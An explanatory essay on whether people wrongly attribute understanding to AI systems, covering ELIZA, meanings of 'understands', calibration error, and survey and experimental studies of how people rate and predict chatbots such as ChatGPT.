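# Do people wrongly attribute human-like understanding to AI systems? How to measure the error and correct it

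## What it means to attribute understanding to a machine, and to be calibrated about it

Anthropomorphism means attributing human properties, including mental ones, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and the weather, and readily with computer programs that answer in words. Attributing understanding to a program is one form of it. A person believes, or acts as if she believes, that the program understands what she typed. She can err by over-attribution, crediting the program with more understanding than tests of it support, or by under-attribution, crediting it with less. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have worked on this problem, often using the same words to mean different things.

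### ELIZA

The standard early case is ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Its maker, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, described how it worked and printed a sample conversation in *ELIZA* (1966). The program ran on interchangeable scripts of rules. The famous script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what the patient says.

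In the printed conversation with ELIZA, a woman types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program replies "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". A reader can trace this reply by hand using the script in Weizenbaum's appendix. ELIZA scans the line from left to right and finds no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well". The next word, "my", is a keyword. The script swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here". Each keyword has a list of templates, which the program tries in order. The first template for "my" requires a family word somewhere after "your". The script tags "mother", "father" and a few others as family words, but it has no entry for "boyfriend", so the template fails. The next template splits the sentence into the text before "your", "your" itself, and the text after it. The first reply rule for that template prints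 "YOUR" followed by the last piece. If the woman had typed "mother", the family template would have matched, and the reply would have been "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY".

ELIZA's last reply in the conversation looks the most like insight, but the reader supplies the link between bullies and the boyfriend. The woman types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. From a therapist, this would be an interpretation. Here, ELIZA had saved her earlier sentence about her boyfriend, with a stock opening added, because it contained the keyword "my". "Bullies" contains no keyword, so ELIZA printed the oldest sentence it had saved.

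Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many subjects there were or what he asked them. As *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) documents, he told the better-known story later, in 1967. He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In a 1976 book, he concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

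Anecdotes are weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Berry and Ciston found in archive material that the sample conversation exists in several versions. In one from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, but by 1966 it is her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the text from more than one conversation. Their team has also discussed whether the unnamed women are composites or even inventions, although they hold that the secretary did use the program. Even if the story is exactly true, it records a request for privacy, and a person about to type something personal has reason to send her employer out of the room whatever she thinks of the program. Weizenbaum inferred from her behaviour that she attributed understanding to ELIZA.

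Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation. He points to Weizenbaum's 1962 paper on a program for the board game gomoku, titled "How to make a computer appear intelligent". Weizenbaum's 1966 article on ELIZA outlines an experiment that would degrade the program's performance in controlled steps to identify the point at which subjects no longer find it credible, but it reports no results.

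Weizenbaum's account of why the therapist script worked holds up better. He observed that if you tell a psychiatrist you went for a long boat ride and the reply is "Tell me about boats", you assume the psychiatrist has a purpose, not that he knows nothing about boats. The speaker supplies the background knowledge and the reasoning, then credits the other party with them. Writers later named this tendency the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition, which Berry and Ciston quote, is that people read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that computers put together. By this definition, nobody can call a case an instance of the effect without knowing how much understanding the program has.

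### Why ELIZA does not settle the case of a language model

That part was easy for ELIZA, because the rules are a complete account of the program and the largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 words. Weizenbaum opened his article with the maxim that to explain is to explain away, and a reader who has followed the boyfriend sentence through the script will probably agree.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on often billions of adjustable values. Developers first train it on a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers usually then train the model further on sample dialogues,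 people's ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable answers. To produce text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

Nobody wrote the rules that such a model ends up following. "It only predicts the next token" describes what the first stage of training rewarded, but does not tell us what the network computes in order to predict well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which Li and colleagues trained a model of this type only on legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the state of the board inside the model, and altering it changed the model's behaviour. Saying that the network merely predicted moves would be accurate but would leave out this representation.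 Freire, Nahon and colleagues also caution that being able to decode some information from a network does not show that the network makes robust use of it.

ELIZA shows that people can feel understood by a machine when nothing in it could support that impression. The impression alone is therefore weak evidence of understanding, though it may sometimes be correct. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the sense of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long exchanges with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that a more lasting impression may only be a stronger ELIZA effect. User reports fit both readings, so more of them will not decide between the two.

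### Five things "it understands" can mean

Two people can agree on everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it understands tax law. Often they are making different claims.

In the simplest sense, saying that a machine understands a subject means that it answers questions about the subject correctly. An examiner with an answer key can check this, at least for the questions on the exam.

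A more demanding claim is that the ability transfers to new cases, so that a system which solves a problem also solves it with other numbers, other names or an unfamiliar setting. Weizenbaum proposed a similar criterion when he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether the subject can draw valid conclusions from what it has been told, not whether it can keep a conversation going. In language models, transfer must be tested separately because the training text may have contained the question or a near copy. A correct output can therefore come from working through a problem or from reproducing a pattern in the training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their work on moral judgement, which Freire and colleagues summarise. The linguist's distinction between performance, which is what a system does under particular test conditions, and competence, which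 is what it is able to do, applies here. Teachers who infer a pupil's competence from a few good answers rely on long experience of pupils.

Someone who says a machine understands may instead mean that it works by human-like steps. A chess engine finds excellent moves in positions it has never met by searching through far more positions than any player could consider. It therefore meets the standards of correctness and transfer, but not this one. People still say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has defended this habit as often the most practical way to predict the next move. Freire and colleagues stress that Dennett's defence does not commit him to any view of what goes on inside the program.

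Attributing understanding to a system can also mean claiming that its words are connected to the world. Bender and Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and finally takes one person's place. It manages small talk but fails when a good reply depends on circumstances it has never observed. Bender and Koller conclude that exposure to the form of language does not by itself give access to meaning. As Freire and colleagues point out, this conclusion requires a theory in which words get their meaning from their relation to the outside world and to speakers' intentions. If a word's meaning lies instead in its relations to other words, as distributional semantics holds, a model trained on text has much of what it needs. Many current systems can take in images and operate other software, which makes them less like the octopus,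 but how much less also depends on the theory of meaning.

Finally, a person may believe that the system has conscious experience, meaning that it feels like something to be that system. Most experts doubt this of present systems but are less sure about future ones. Freire and colleagues report that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems at the time were conscious, and 82% rejected or leaned against it. In a separate survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they would exist by 2100.

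A user can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Suppose a tenant describes a failing boiler to a chatbot and gets the right diagnosis. She believes that it answers such questions correctly, and tests support her. She also believes that when the chatbot writes "your boiler", it refers to the boiler in her kitchen as a plumber standing there would. If that is false, she is right about the chatbot's accuracy but wrong about its connection to the world. This mistake matters in practice because a plumber would have noticed the blocked vent that she never mentioned. Telling her that the chatbot "doesn't really understand" would misdescribe the part she has right. Philosophers dispute which of the five claims should count as "understanding", but one can find and correct her mistake without settling that dispute.

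### Calibration, for a machine and for a person's beliefs about it

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Similarly, if a model attaches a confidence to each answer, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right.

The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts *n* answers into groups by their stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

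ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the *m*-th group, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. In an invented example, a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

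A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answers 66% of questions correctly and reports 66% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a person's expectations about a machine. In this table, whose numbers are again invented, someone expects a system to succeed on 90% of the tasks that people find easy and 40% of those they find hard. The system succeeds on 66% of each type, and the two types are equally common.

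| Type of task | Person expects | System scores | Error in the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for humans | 90% | 66% | 24 points too high |
| Hard for humans | 40% | 66% | 26 points too low |
| All tasks | 65% | 66% | 1 point too low |

This person badly overestimates the system on easy questions and badly underestimates it on hard tasks. These errors cancel in the bottom row, where his overall estimate is almost exactly right. The formula averages the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, so the errors don't cancel and the result is 25 points. He will accept bad answers to easy questions without checking them and do hard tasks by hand that he could have delegated. Telling him that the system is right about two times in three would not help, because on average he already thinks so.

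His mistake is an example of projection, which means predicting what a machine will do from what is true of humans. Experiments have tested how common it is. Anyone measuring calibration should group predictions with a particular error in mind. Suppose the same person had expected the system to score 65% on every task, and it had scored 95% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Sorting by stated confidence would have put every prediction in one group and shown a gap of only one point. Sorting by type of task would have shown that he underestimated the system on easy tasks and overestimated it on hard ones.

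Calibration in this strict sense requires outcomes we can score, such as whether a model answers correctly and whether its abilities transfer to new tasks. Experiments can partly test whether it works by human-like steps. For conscious experience, we have no observed frequency to compare a belief with, so we can only compare the belief with the arguments and the spread of informed opinion.

### Mutual calibration

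The errors described so far are all in people's expectations. But people form those expectations partly from what a system displays about itself, which can make the expectations more or less accurate. Mutual calibration, by one definition, means that people's expectations match what the system does and that the system's signals about itself let people form such expectations.

ELIZA usually concealed its failures to understand. When an input contained no keyword, its script rotated through four stock replies. One of them, "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY", was accurate, but the others, such as "PLEASE GO ON", gave no sign of the failure. The script also included "I UNDERSTAND" as the fourth reply in its rotation of responses to the word "yes". Weizenbaum acknowledged that concealing the program's lack of understanding had been one of its main objectives so far, and wrote that a useful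 successor would have to reveal its misunderstandings instead.

The term has no settled meaning. In *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023) use a related term for teams in which human and machine continuously adapt their beliefs, attitudes and behaviour to each other to optimise trust and team performance. They consider trust calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is; too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Their notion is more demanding than the definition above because the machine must also adjust to the human. It also concerns trust, which a person can withhold from a system even when she judges its abilities correctly.

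Their work also includes a case in which people applied an expectation too broadly. Participants supervised four automated aids that identified targets in images from drones. In one condition, three aids were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time. Participants who had been told about the faulty aid checked the three perfect ones more often, and reported trusting them less, than participants did when all four were perfect. True information about one aid had made people underestimate the reliability of the others. Training combined with feedback on the system's performance produced the best checking behaviour, and designers have other ways to adjust people's expectations and the system to each other.

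### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability and explanation also get confused in this work. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "interpretability" to mean methods for finding out from a model's internals how it computes its outputs, as in the Othello experiment. An explanation is anything shown to a person to account for an output, such as a highlighted phrase in a loan application or a chatbot's written reason for recommending a hotel. That reason may or may not describe what produced the recommendation.

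Papers define "explanation" and "interpretation" differently, so a reader has to check how each paper uses them. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, assigns the words nearly the other way round. In that report, an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for the user's purposes. In its example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

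The distinction matters for correcting beliefs, whatever terms are used for it. Engineers can learn a great deal about a network's internals without helping its users predict its behavior, and a fluent written explanation can leave users confident but wrong.

### The order of work

Anyone who suspects that a person or group has the wrong idea of a system should first specify which sense of "understands" is at issue, because testing whether the system answers correctly can't show whether a user is wrong to believe it is conscious. The next step is to measure the user's belief. Weizenbaum inferred his secretary's belief from her request that he leave the room, but it would have been better to ask her, or to have her predict what the program would print next. The system should then be tested on the same kinds of task that the person made predictions about, so that the results are comparable.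 The gap between predicted and actual performance should be calculated separately for each type of task, recording whether the person overestimated or underestimated the system. Otherwise, an overestimate of 24 points on one type of task and an underestimate of 26 points on another could average out to near zero and look like accuracy.

Only this measurement shows what to correct. The person in the table's example needs to expect less of the system on easy tasks and more on hard ones. A general warning about AI would make his error on hard tasks worse. After the correction, the measurement has to be repeated with tasks he has not seen, because he may have memorised how the system did on the old ones. If the developer has updated the model since the first test, the system also needs to be tested again.

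## Measuring how much understanding people attribute

### Asking directly

The simplest way to learn what people attribute to a chatbot is to ask them. The University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* summarises a survey about consciousness that the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming ran with 300 US residents in July 2023. Respondents read a short description of ChatGPT and rated it from 1 (it "clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 (it clearly does). A third of them chose 1, and the average rating was about 26.

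People who used ChatGPT more gave it higher ratings. Colombatto told Imprint, the university's student newspaper, that she and Fleming had expected the reverse, since frequent users might come to see the program as a tool. Each person took the survey only once, so the results don't show whether using ChatGPT raises the rating or whether people who already sense a mind in it use it more.

Press coverage overstated the two-thirds figure. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that most people think language models have conscious experiences "just like humans", but that majority includes everyone who chose 2 out of 100. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 US adults in the summer of 2024. They found that 57% chose a number above 1,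 and the median was 6. They suspect that the drop since 2023 reflects a different sample more than a change in opinion. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* found that 74% of 1,736 people in a Polish online panel attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT.

A rating of 6 could mean that the respondent thinks ChatGPT has a faint sort of experience, or that it almost certainly has none. The Waterloo release describes the scale as a measure of how much consciousness people see, while Live Science describes it as a measure of how sure they are. Someone who thinks consciousness very unlikely but isn't willing to say "clearly" has to pick a number above 1, and is then counted in the majority reported in the headline. If 6 means a probability of 6%, it is not far from the median of 1% that AI researchers gave for the same year.

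The scale may also lead respondents to attribute some consciousness to AI, because only one of its 100 points denies it entirely. *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a dissertation from the University of British Columbia, shows that format can matter in a study of a different subject. People preferred human-made art to AI-made art more strongly when they had to choose between the two than when they gave each a number. To check a consciousness survey for a similar effect, a researcher can randomly give half the respondents the scale and the other half a choice of "yes", "no" and "don't know". If the share of respondents who attribute consciousness to AI differs a lot between the halves, the format is producing much of the result.

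### Rating many capacities

Asking people whether a chatbot is conscious doesn't measure most of the capacities they rely on when they ask it for help. Psychologists who study mind perception, or how people attribute mental capacities to things, therefore ask about many capacities at once. They then look for groups of capacities whose ratings rise and fall together across respondents. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found two such groups in ratings of people, animals, robots and other characters. One is agency, which covers capacities such as planning, self-control and communication, and the other is experience, which covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger.

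People rate ChatGPT much higher on intelligence than on experience. Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate it from 1 to 100 on 20 capacities, ten of each kind. The items the researchers grouped as intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and planning, averaged 59, while experience items such as fear, guilt and happiness averaged 12. A single score for how much mind people see in ChatGPT would hide this difference.

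A score of 59 is hard to interpret on its own, so it helps to have people rate familiar things too. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) did this with 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below adults. They rated only robots lower than ChatGPT on experience.

The dimensions a study finds depend partly on which capacities it asks about. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used 40 capacities, including bodily ones such as feeling tired, and found three groups, which they call cognitive, emotional and physiological. They could not have found the physiological group without bodily items on the list. Respondents gave high ratings to the cognitive group, which included "knowing things" and "reasoning about things", and low ratings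 to the emotional group, which included "having thoughts" and "holding beliefs". Philosophers usually hold that knowing something requires believing it. If respondents attribute knowledge to a language model but doubt that it has beliefs, they probably mean something weaker by "knows", such as having the information available.

### Changing how the model is presented

Surveys show that ratings differ but not why, so Chen and colleagues ran an experiment. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes, or no video. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and a passage on learning from data. One presented the models as machines and described the mechanism that generates text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented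 them as companions with agency and intentions of their own. Participants then rated the 40 capacities from 1 to 7.

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. To check whether viewers were just repeating what the narrator had told them, Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and the difference remained. Ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness barely changed, which suggests that participants weren't raising every rating to please the researchers. Some may still have guessed the purpose of the study and raised only the answers that seemed plausible. The effect appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants and a shorter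 list of ten capacities.

Watching any of the videos also raised people's confidence in their ratings by about half a point out of seven. The videos gave people different information, so the increase in confidence can't have reflected greater accuracy in every group.

Stone found no such effect on ratings when he varied whether a news story described the model with human-like or computational metaphors. The two results are compatible, because a video that spends minutes presenting language models as potential companions is a much stronger influence than the wording of a news story. Most people encounter something closer to the news story.

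### Counting mental verbs

Researchers can also study attribution without questioning people, by counting how often writers use verbs such as "knows", "thinks" or "learns" with an AI system as the subject. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University did this with news writing from around the world. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even "learns" did not always imply, in context, that the technology was like a person.

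This method requires reading each sentence in context. A raw count of mental verbs would record an attribution in "the system needs more memory", where "needs" only states a requirement, as in "the car needs petrol". It would also miss the attribution in "my chatbot is a loyal friend", which contains no mental verb. To guard against such errors, two people can independently classify a sample of sentences and check how often they agree. The result also concerns journalists, who write under editors, and is only indirect evidence of what their readers believe.

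Even in casual speech, "it knows" may be shorthand. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a user who accepts that ChatGPT works without any awareness but still finds it hard to avoid words like "know" and "understand". Those words help him write prompts, anticipate the program's behaviour and describe its errors. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of predicting ChatGPT's answers by treating it as a helpful and honest assistant with suitable beliefs and goals. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

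When a user says that a chatbot "knows" something, he may mean it literally or as shorthand. Researchers can ask him which he means, but people may deny a belief they act on. It is more informative to find a case where the two meanings lead to different expectations. Suppose he says the chatbot knows his sister is ill because he mentioned it on Monday. On Friday he starts a new conversation, in a product that keeps no record of earlier ones. If he expects the chatbot to take her illness into account, he has assumed that it remembers as a friend would. If he pastes in Monday's message again, he was using shorthand.

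### Watching what people do

Measuring behaviour seems to avoid these problems of wording. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It contradicted the participant's first answer 39% of the time, and participants switched in 58% of those cases.

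People who gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings did not switch more often, which is evidence against the idea that seeing a conscious mind in it makes people defer to it. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.10, and the data were about fifty times more probable if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more, while those who gave it higher ratings for experience switched somewhat less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional adviser as volatile or biased on a question of fact.

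On the questionnaire, however, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Someone who had used only the questionnaire would have concluded that belief in machine consciousness makes people rely on machines. The researchers found the difference because they took both measurements from the same participants.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of attributed understanding. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' own first answers were right equally often, to within a percentage point. Each question had only two options, so whenever the advice and the participant disagreed, exactly one was right, and each was right in about half of these cases. A participant who always switched would therefore have done about as well as one who never did. Switching alone doesn't show whether a participant credited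 ChatGPT with knowledge of Colombia or had simply been guessing herself. To find out, a researcher could show other participants the same advice but attribute it to an earlier participant. Any extra switching when the advice is attributed to ChatGPT would measure the effect of the name.

Chen and colleagues also found a gap between ratings and behaviour. In their August 2025 study, participants answered eight obscure two-option questions with the help of Theta, a fictitious language model. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, ranging from 74% to 77% depending on which video they had watched. The companion video changed what people believed about language models but did not measurably change how often they relied on one. The machine video reduced agreement when Theta contradicted itself, to 57% compared with 62% for participants overall, though each person saw only four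 such answers.

Using Theta also changed some beliefs. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the models after the questions gave a cognitive rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them beforehand. In the population task, by contrast, the accuracy of the advice did not affect how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was. Half of Theta's answers contained a contradiction that anyone could see on the screen, whereas nothing in the population task showed participants which advice was wrong. Errors may lower people's opinion of a system only when people can recognise them, which is least likely on the subjects where they need help.

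### Why people attribute minds to machines

The most widely used psychological account of anthropomorphism, proposed by Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo in 2007, holds that three factors make it more or less likely. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. Everyone knows more about being human than about being anything else, and the more a thing looks or acts like a person, the more readily that knowledge seems to apply. The second is the wish to explain and predict. Someone who has no better model of a puzzling machine can make sense of it by treating it as having intentions. The third is the need for company, so lonely people should be more inclined to treat an object as a companion.

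Chatbots seem to fit all three. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* suggests that limited understanding of how language models work, the models' human-like behaviour and unmet social needs probably explain its Polish results. This is an interpretation. The associations the paper reports are with age, education and political leaning, and all are small.

Colombatto and colleagues found that the more people used companion apps such as Replika, the more conscious they rated ChatGPT. General chatbot use had no detectable relation to the ratings once the analysis accounted for use of companion apps and voice assistants. This fits the factor about company, though people who readily see minds in machines may also be more likely to download companion apps. The 2023 result that heavier ChatGPT users gave higher ratings may partly reflect users who also used companion apps.

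The evidence on understanding the mechanism is less favourable to the theory. If people attribute minds to models because they lack a better explanation, learning how the models generate text should lower their ratings. Chen and colleagues' machine video explained this, and its viewers gave about the same ratings as people who had seen no video. The emotional ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. Five minutes may be too short for such a lesson. Knowing how a model produces its text may also give people no reason to think it reasons or remembers any less.

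In a separate line of work, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues studied in the 1990s how people behave towards ordinary computers. They found that people apply norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers, and judge their personalities, even while recognising them as machines. This result is known as "computers are social actors" and is summarised in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). Recent experiments extend this work to language models. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to write like an anxious person or an extrovert, or to mirror the participant's own personality. They found that people affiliate with a system that shares their traits, even though participants knew throughout that it was artificial.

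Social behaviour is therefore poor evidence of belief. Someone who thanks a chatbot may think that it appreciates thanks, or may simply be polite out of habit. The request for privacy by Weizenbaum's secretary is ambiguous in the same way. People do still behave differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit it. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but only when participants didn't know they were bots.

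### Linguistic pareidolia

Pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud or an electrical socket. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind in text because the words resemble what minds produce, even when the words are not sufficient evidence of one. They attribute this perception to the text's coherence, self-reference, emotional expression and apparent responsiveness.

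This overlaps largely with the ELIZA effect and, like it, applies only when the evidence falls short. Freire and colleagues accept that attributing psychological properties to an artificial system is not always a mistake. The analogy with seeing a face in a cloud is also imperfect, because no face helped shape the cloud, whereas a language model learned its patterns from text that people wrote. Its output therefore contains traces of real understanding, at least that of the writers.

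Still, the proposal adds two useful things. One is a prediction that researchers can test by varying the self-reference or feeling in a model's replies while keeping the information the same. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey that supports part of this prediction. How conscious a model seemed in dialogue depended less on how much it appeared to know than on whether it expressed emotion and reflected on its own thinking, for example by saying it might be wrong. But the same cue raised some people's ratings and lowered others', whereas most people see a face in a cloud when it is shown to them.

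People can have an impression without believing it. Someone who sees a face in an electrical socket still sees it after reminding herself that it is a socket, and she never concludes that the socket can see her. Many chatbot users may similarly have a vivid sense of talking to someone, yet give the chatbot a low rating for consciousness in a survey. Researchers could distinguish these users from those who believe the impression by asking both "does it feel as if someone is there?" and "do you think someone is?" Users who have only the impression don't need their beliefs corrected, although the impression may still affect how they behave.

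### From a rating to an error

*AI models as consciousness attributors* separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of whether, and on what basis, people say it is. A survey measures only what people say, so a high rating alone doesn't show that they are mistaken. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* nonetheless discusses Colombatto and Fleming's survey under the heading "Over-attribution to LLMs". Expert doubt about conscious machines gives some reason to call a rating of 90 too high, but much less reason to object to a rating of 6.

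A high rating on the cognitive items does not show that a participant was wrong. Chen and colleagues' list included "doing computations". A language model produces every word by computation, so a participant who rated this capacity 7 out of 7 was right, and one who rated it 2 was under-attributing. The correct rating for "remembering things" depends on whether the product stores earlier conversations. The companion video raised the average cognitive rating from about 4.5 to 5, but the experiment doesn't show which average is more accurate.

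Researchers can check people's judgments of an AI system against what the system does if they ask for predictions instead of ratings. A question such as "To what extent is ChatGPT capable of planning?" has no correct answer to compare ratings with. Researchers could instead ask people how likely ChatGPT is to draw up a three-day itinerary for a family of five without booking two museums for the same hour, and then run the test.

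## Measuring what people expect a system to get right

People revise their expectations as they watch a system work, so it helps to ask for their predictions twice. The participant looks at a task and estimates the chance that the system will get it right. The experimenter shows her how the system did on a different task, then asks about the original task again. The experimenter then compares both estimates with how the system does on tasks of that kind.

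In a hypothetical case, a participant gives ChatGPT a 70% chance of finding the area of a trapezium, then lowers her estimate to 45% after seeing it get a simple subtraction wrong. If ChatGPT solves 80% of such area problems, her first estimate was 10 points too low and her second was 35 points too low, so most of her final error came from how she interpreted one mistake.

A second group should make the same predictions about a person. Without that comparison, a researcher can't tell whether people judge a machine's work differently from a person's. Paying participants for accurate predictions also helps, as does having them try each problem first so that they know how hard it is.

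### What one answer reveals about ability

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) start from a model of how people judge one another. Their Ability Model represents a person's ability in a subject as a single number, θ, and a task's difficulty as another, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

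For example, suppose a teacher has a new pupil who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 15%.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Success on an easy problem | 98 / (98 + 80) = 55% |
| Success on a hard problem | 60 / (60 + 15) = 80% |
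| Failure on a hard problem | 40 / (40 + 85) = 32% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 2 / (2 + 20) = 9% |

When a student answers an easy question correctly, the teacher's estimate of the student's ability barely changes, because nearly everyone gets it right. A wrong answer lowers her estimate a lot for the same reason. She is reasoning correctly, and testing agencies score school exams with statistical models that have the same properties.

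The trouble starts when she applies this reasoning to a machine, because she knows which problems are hard for people and doesn't know which are hard for the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty she perceives as a mixture of the two:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

At λ = 0, a person judges the machine by its own pattern of difficulty, and at λ = 1, she projects the human pattern completely. When λ is above 0, the model predicts that people will expect a machine to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. It also predicts that a single failure will lower their confidence more if the task is easy for humans, and that a single success will raise it more if the task is hard for humans.

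### 414 maths problems

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict how well ChatGPT would do. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Many had never appeared online, so they were less likely to be in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong.

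The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. Its success had no detectable relation to how hard people found a problem. It failed about one in five of the problems that nearly everyone could solve and about one in five of those that hardly anyone could, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other.

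| | Predictions about a person | Predictions about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted success | 64% | 80% |
| Actual success | 67% | 82% |
| Predicted success, easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Predicted success, hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in prediction per 10 points of human difficulty | −6.5 points | −3.2 points |

People's average estimate of ChatGPT's performance was within two points of the truth, but their estimates for each type of problem were far off. They expected too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. These errors cancelled out in the average, as they did for the invented person in the calibration example.

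The slope for ChatGPT, −0.32, is about half the slope for people, −0.65. This may be because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths, since a very able pupil's success also falls less steeply as questions get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope for people of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. People may be treating ChatGPT much as they would treat a gifted person, rather than projecting only half of human difficulty onto it.

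The revisions also matched the model's predictions. Based on the fitted slope, people raised their expectations about 13 points more after seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that 87% of people fail than after seeing it solve one that 7% fail. Seeing it fail the easier problem lowered expectations about 5 points more than seeing it fail the harder one. ChatGPT was about equally likely to solve the problems in this set at every level of difficulty, so its failures on easy problems deserved no extra weight.

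Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied the same question with item response theory, a family of statistical models used to score exams. Participants answered questions alongside either another person or an AI system and repeatedly assessed their teammate's performance. They expected the AI to perform better on average than other people, and to vary less across types of problem. The higher average and flatter slope for ChatGPT in the maths experiment fit this result.

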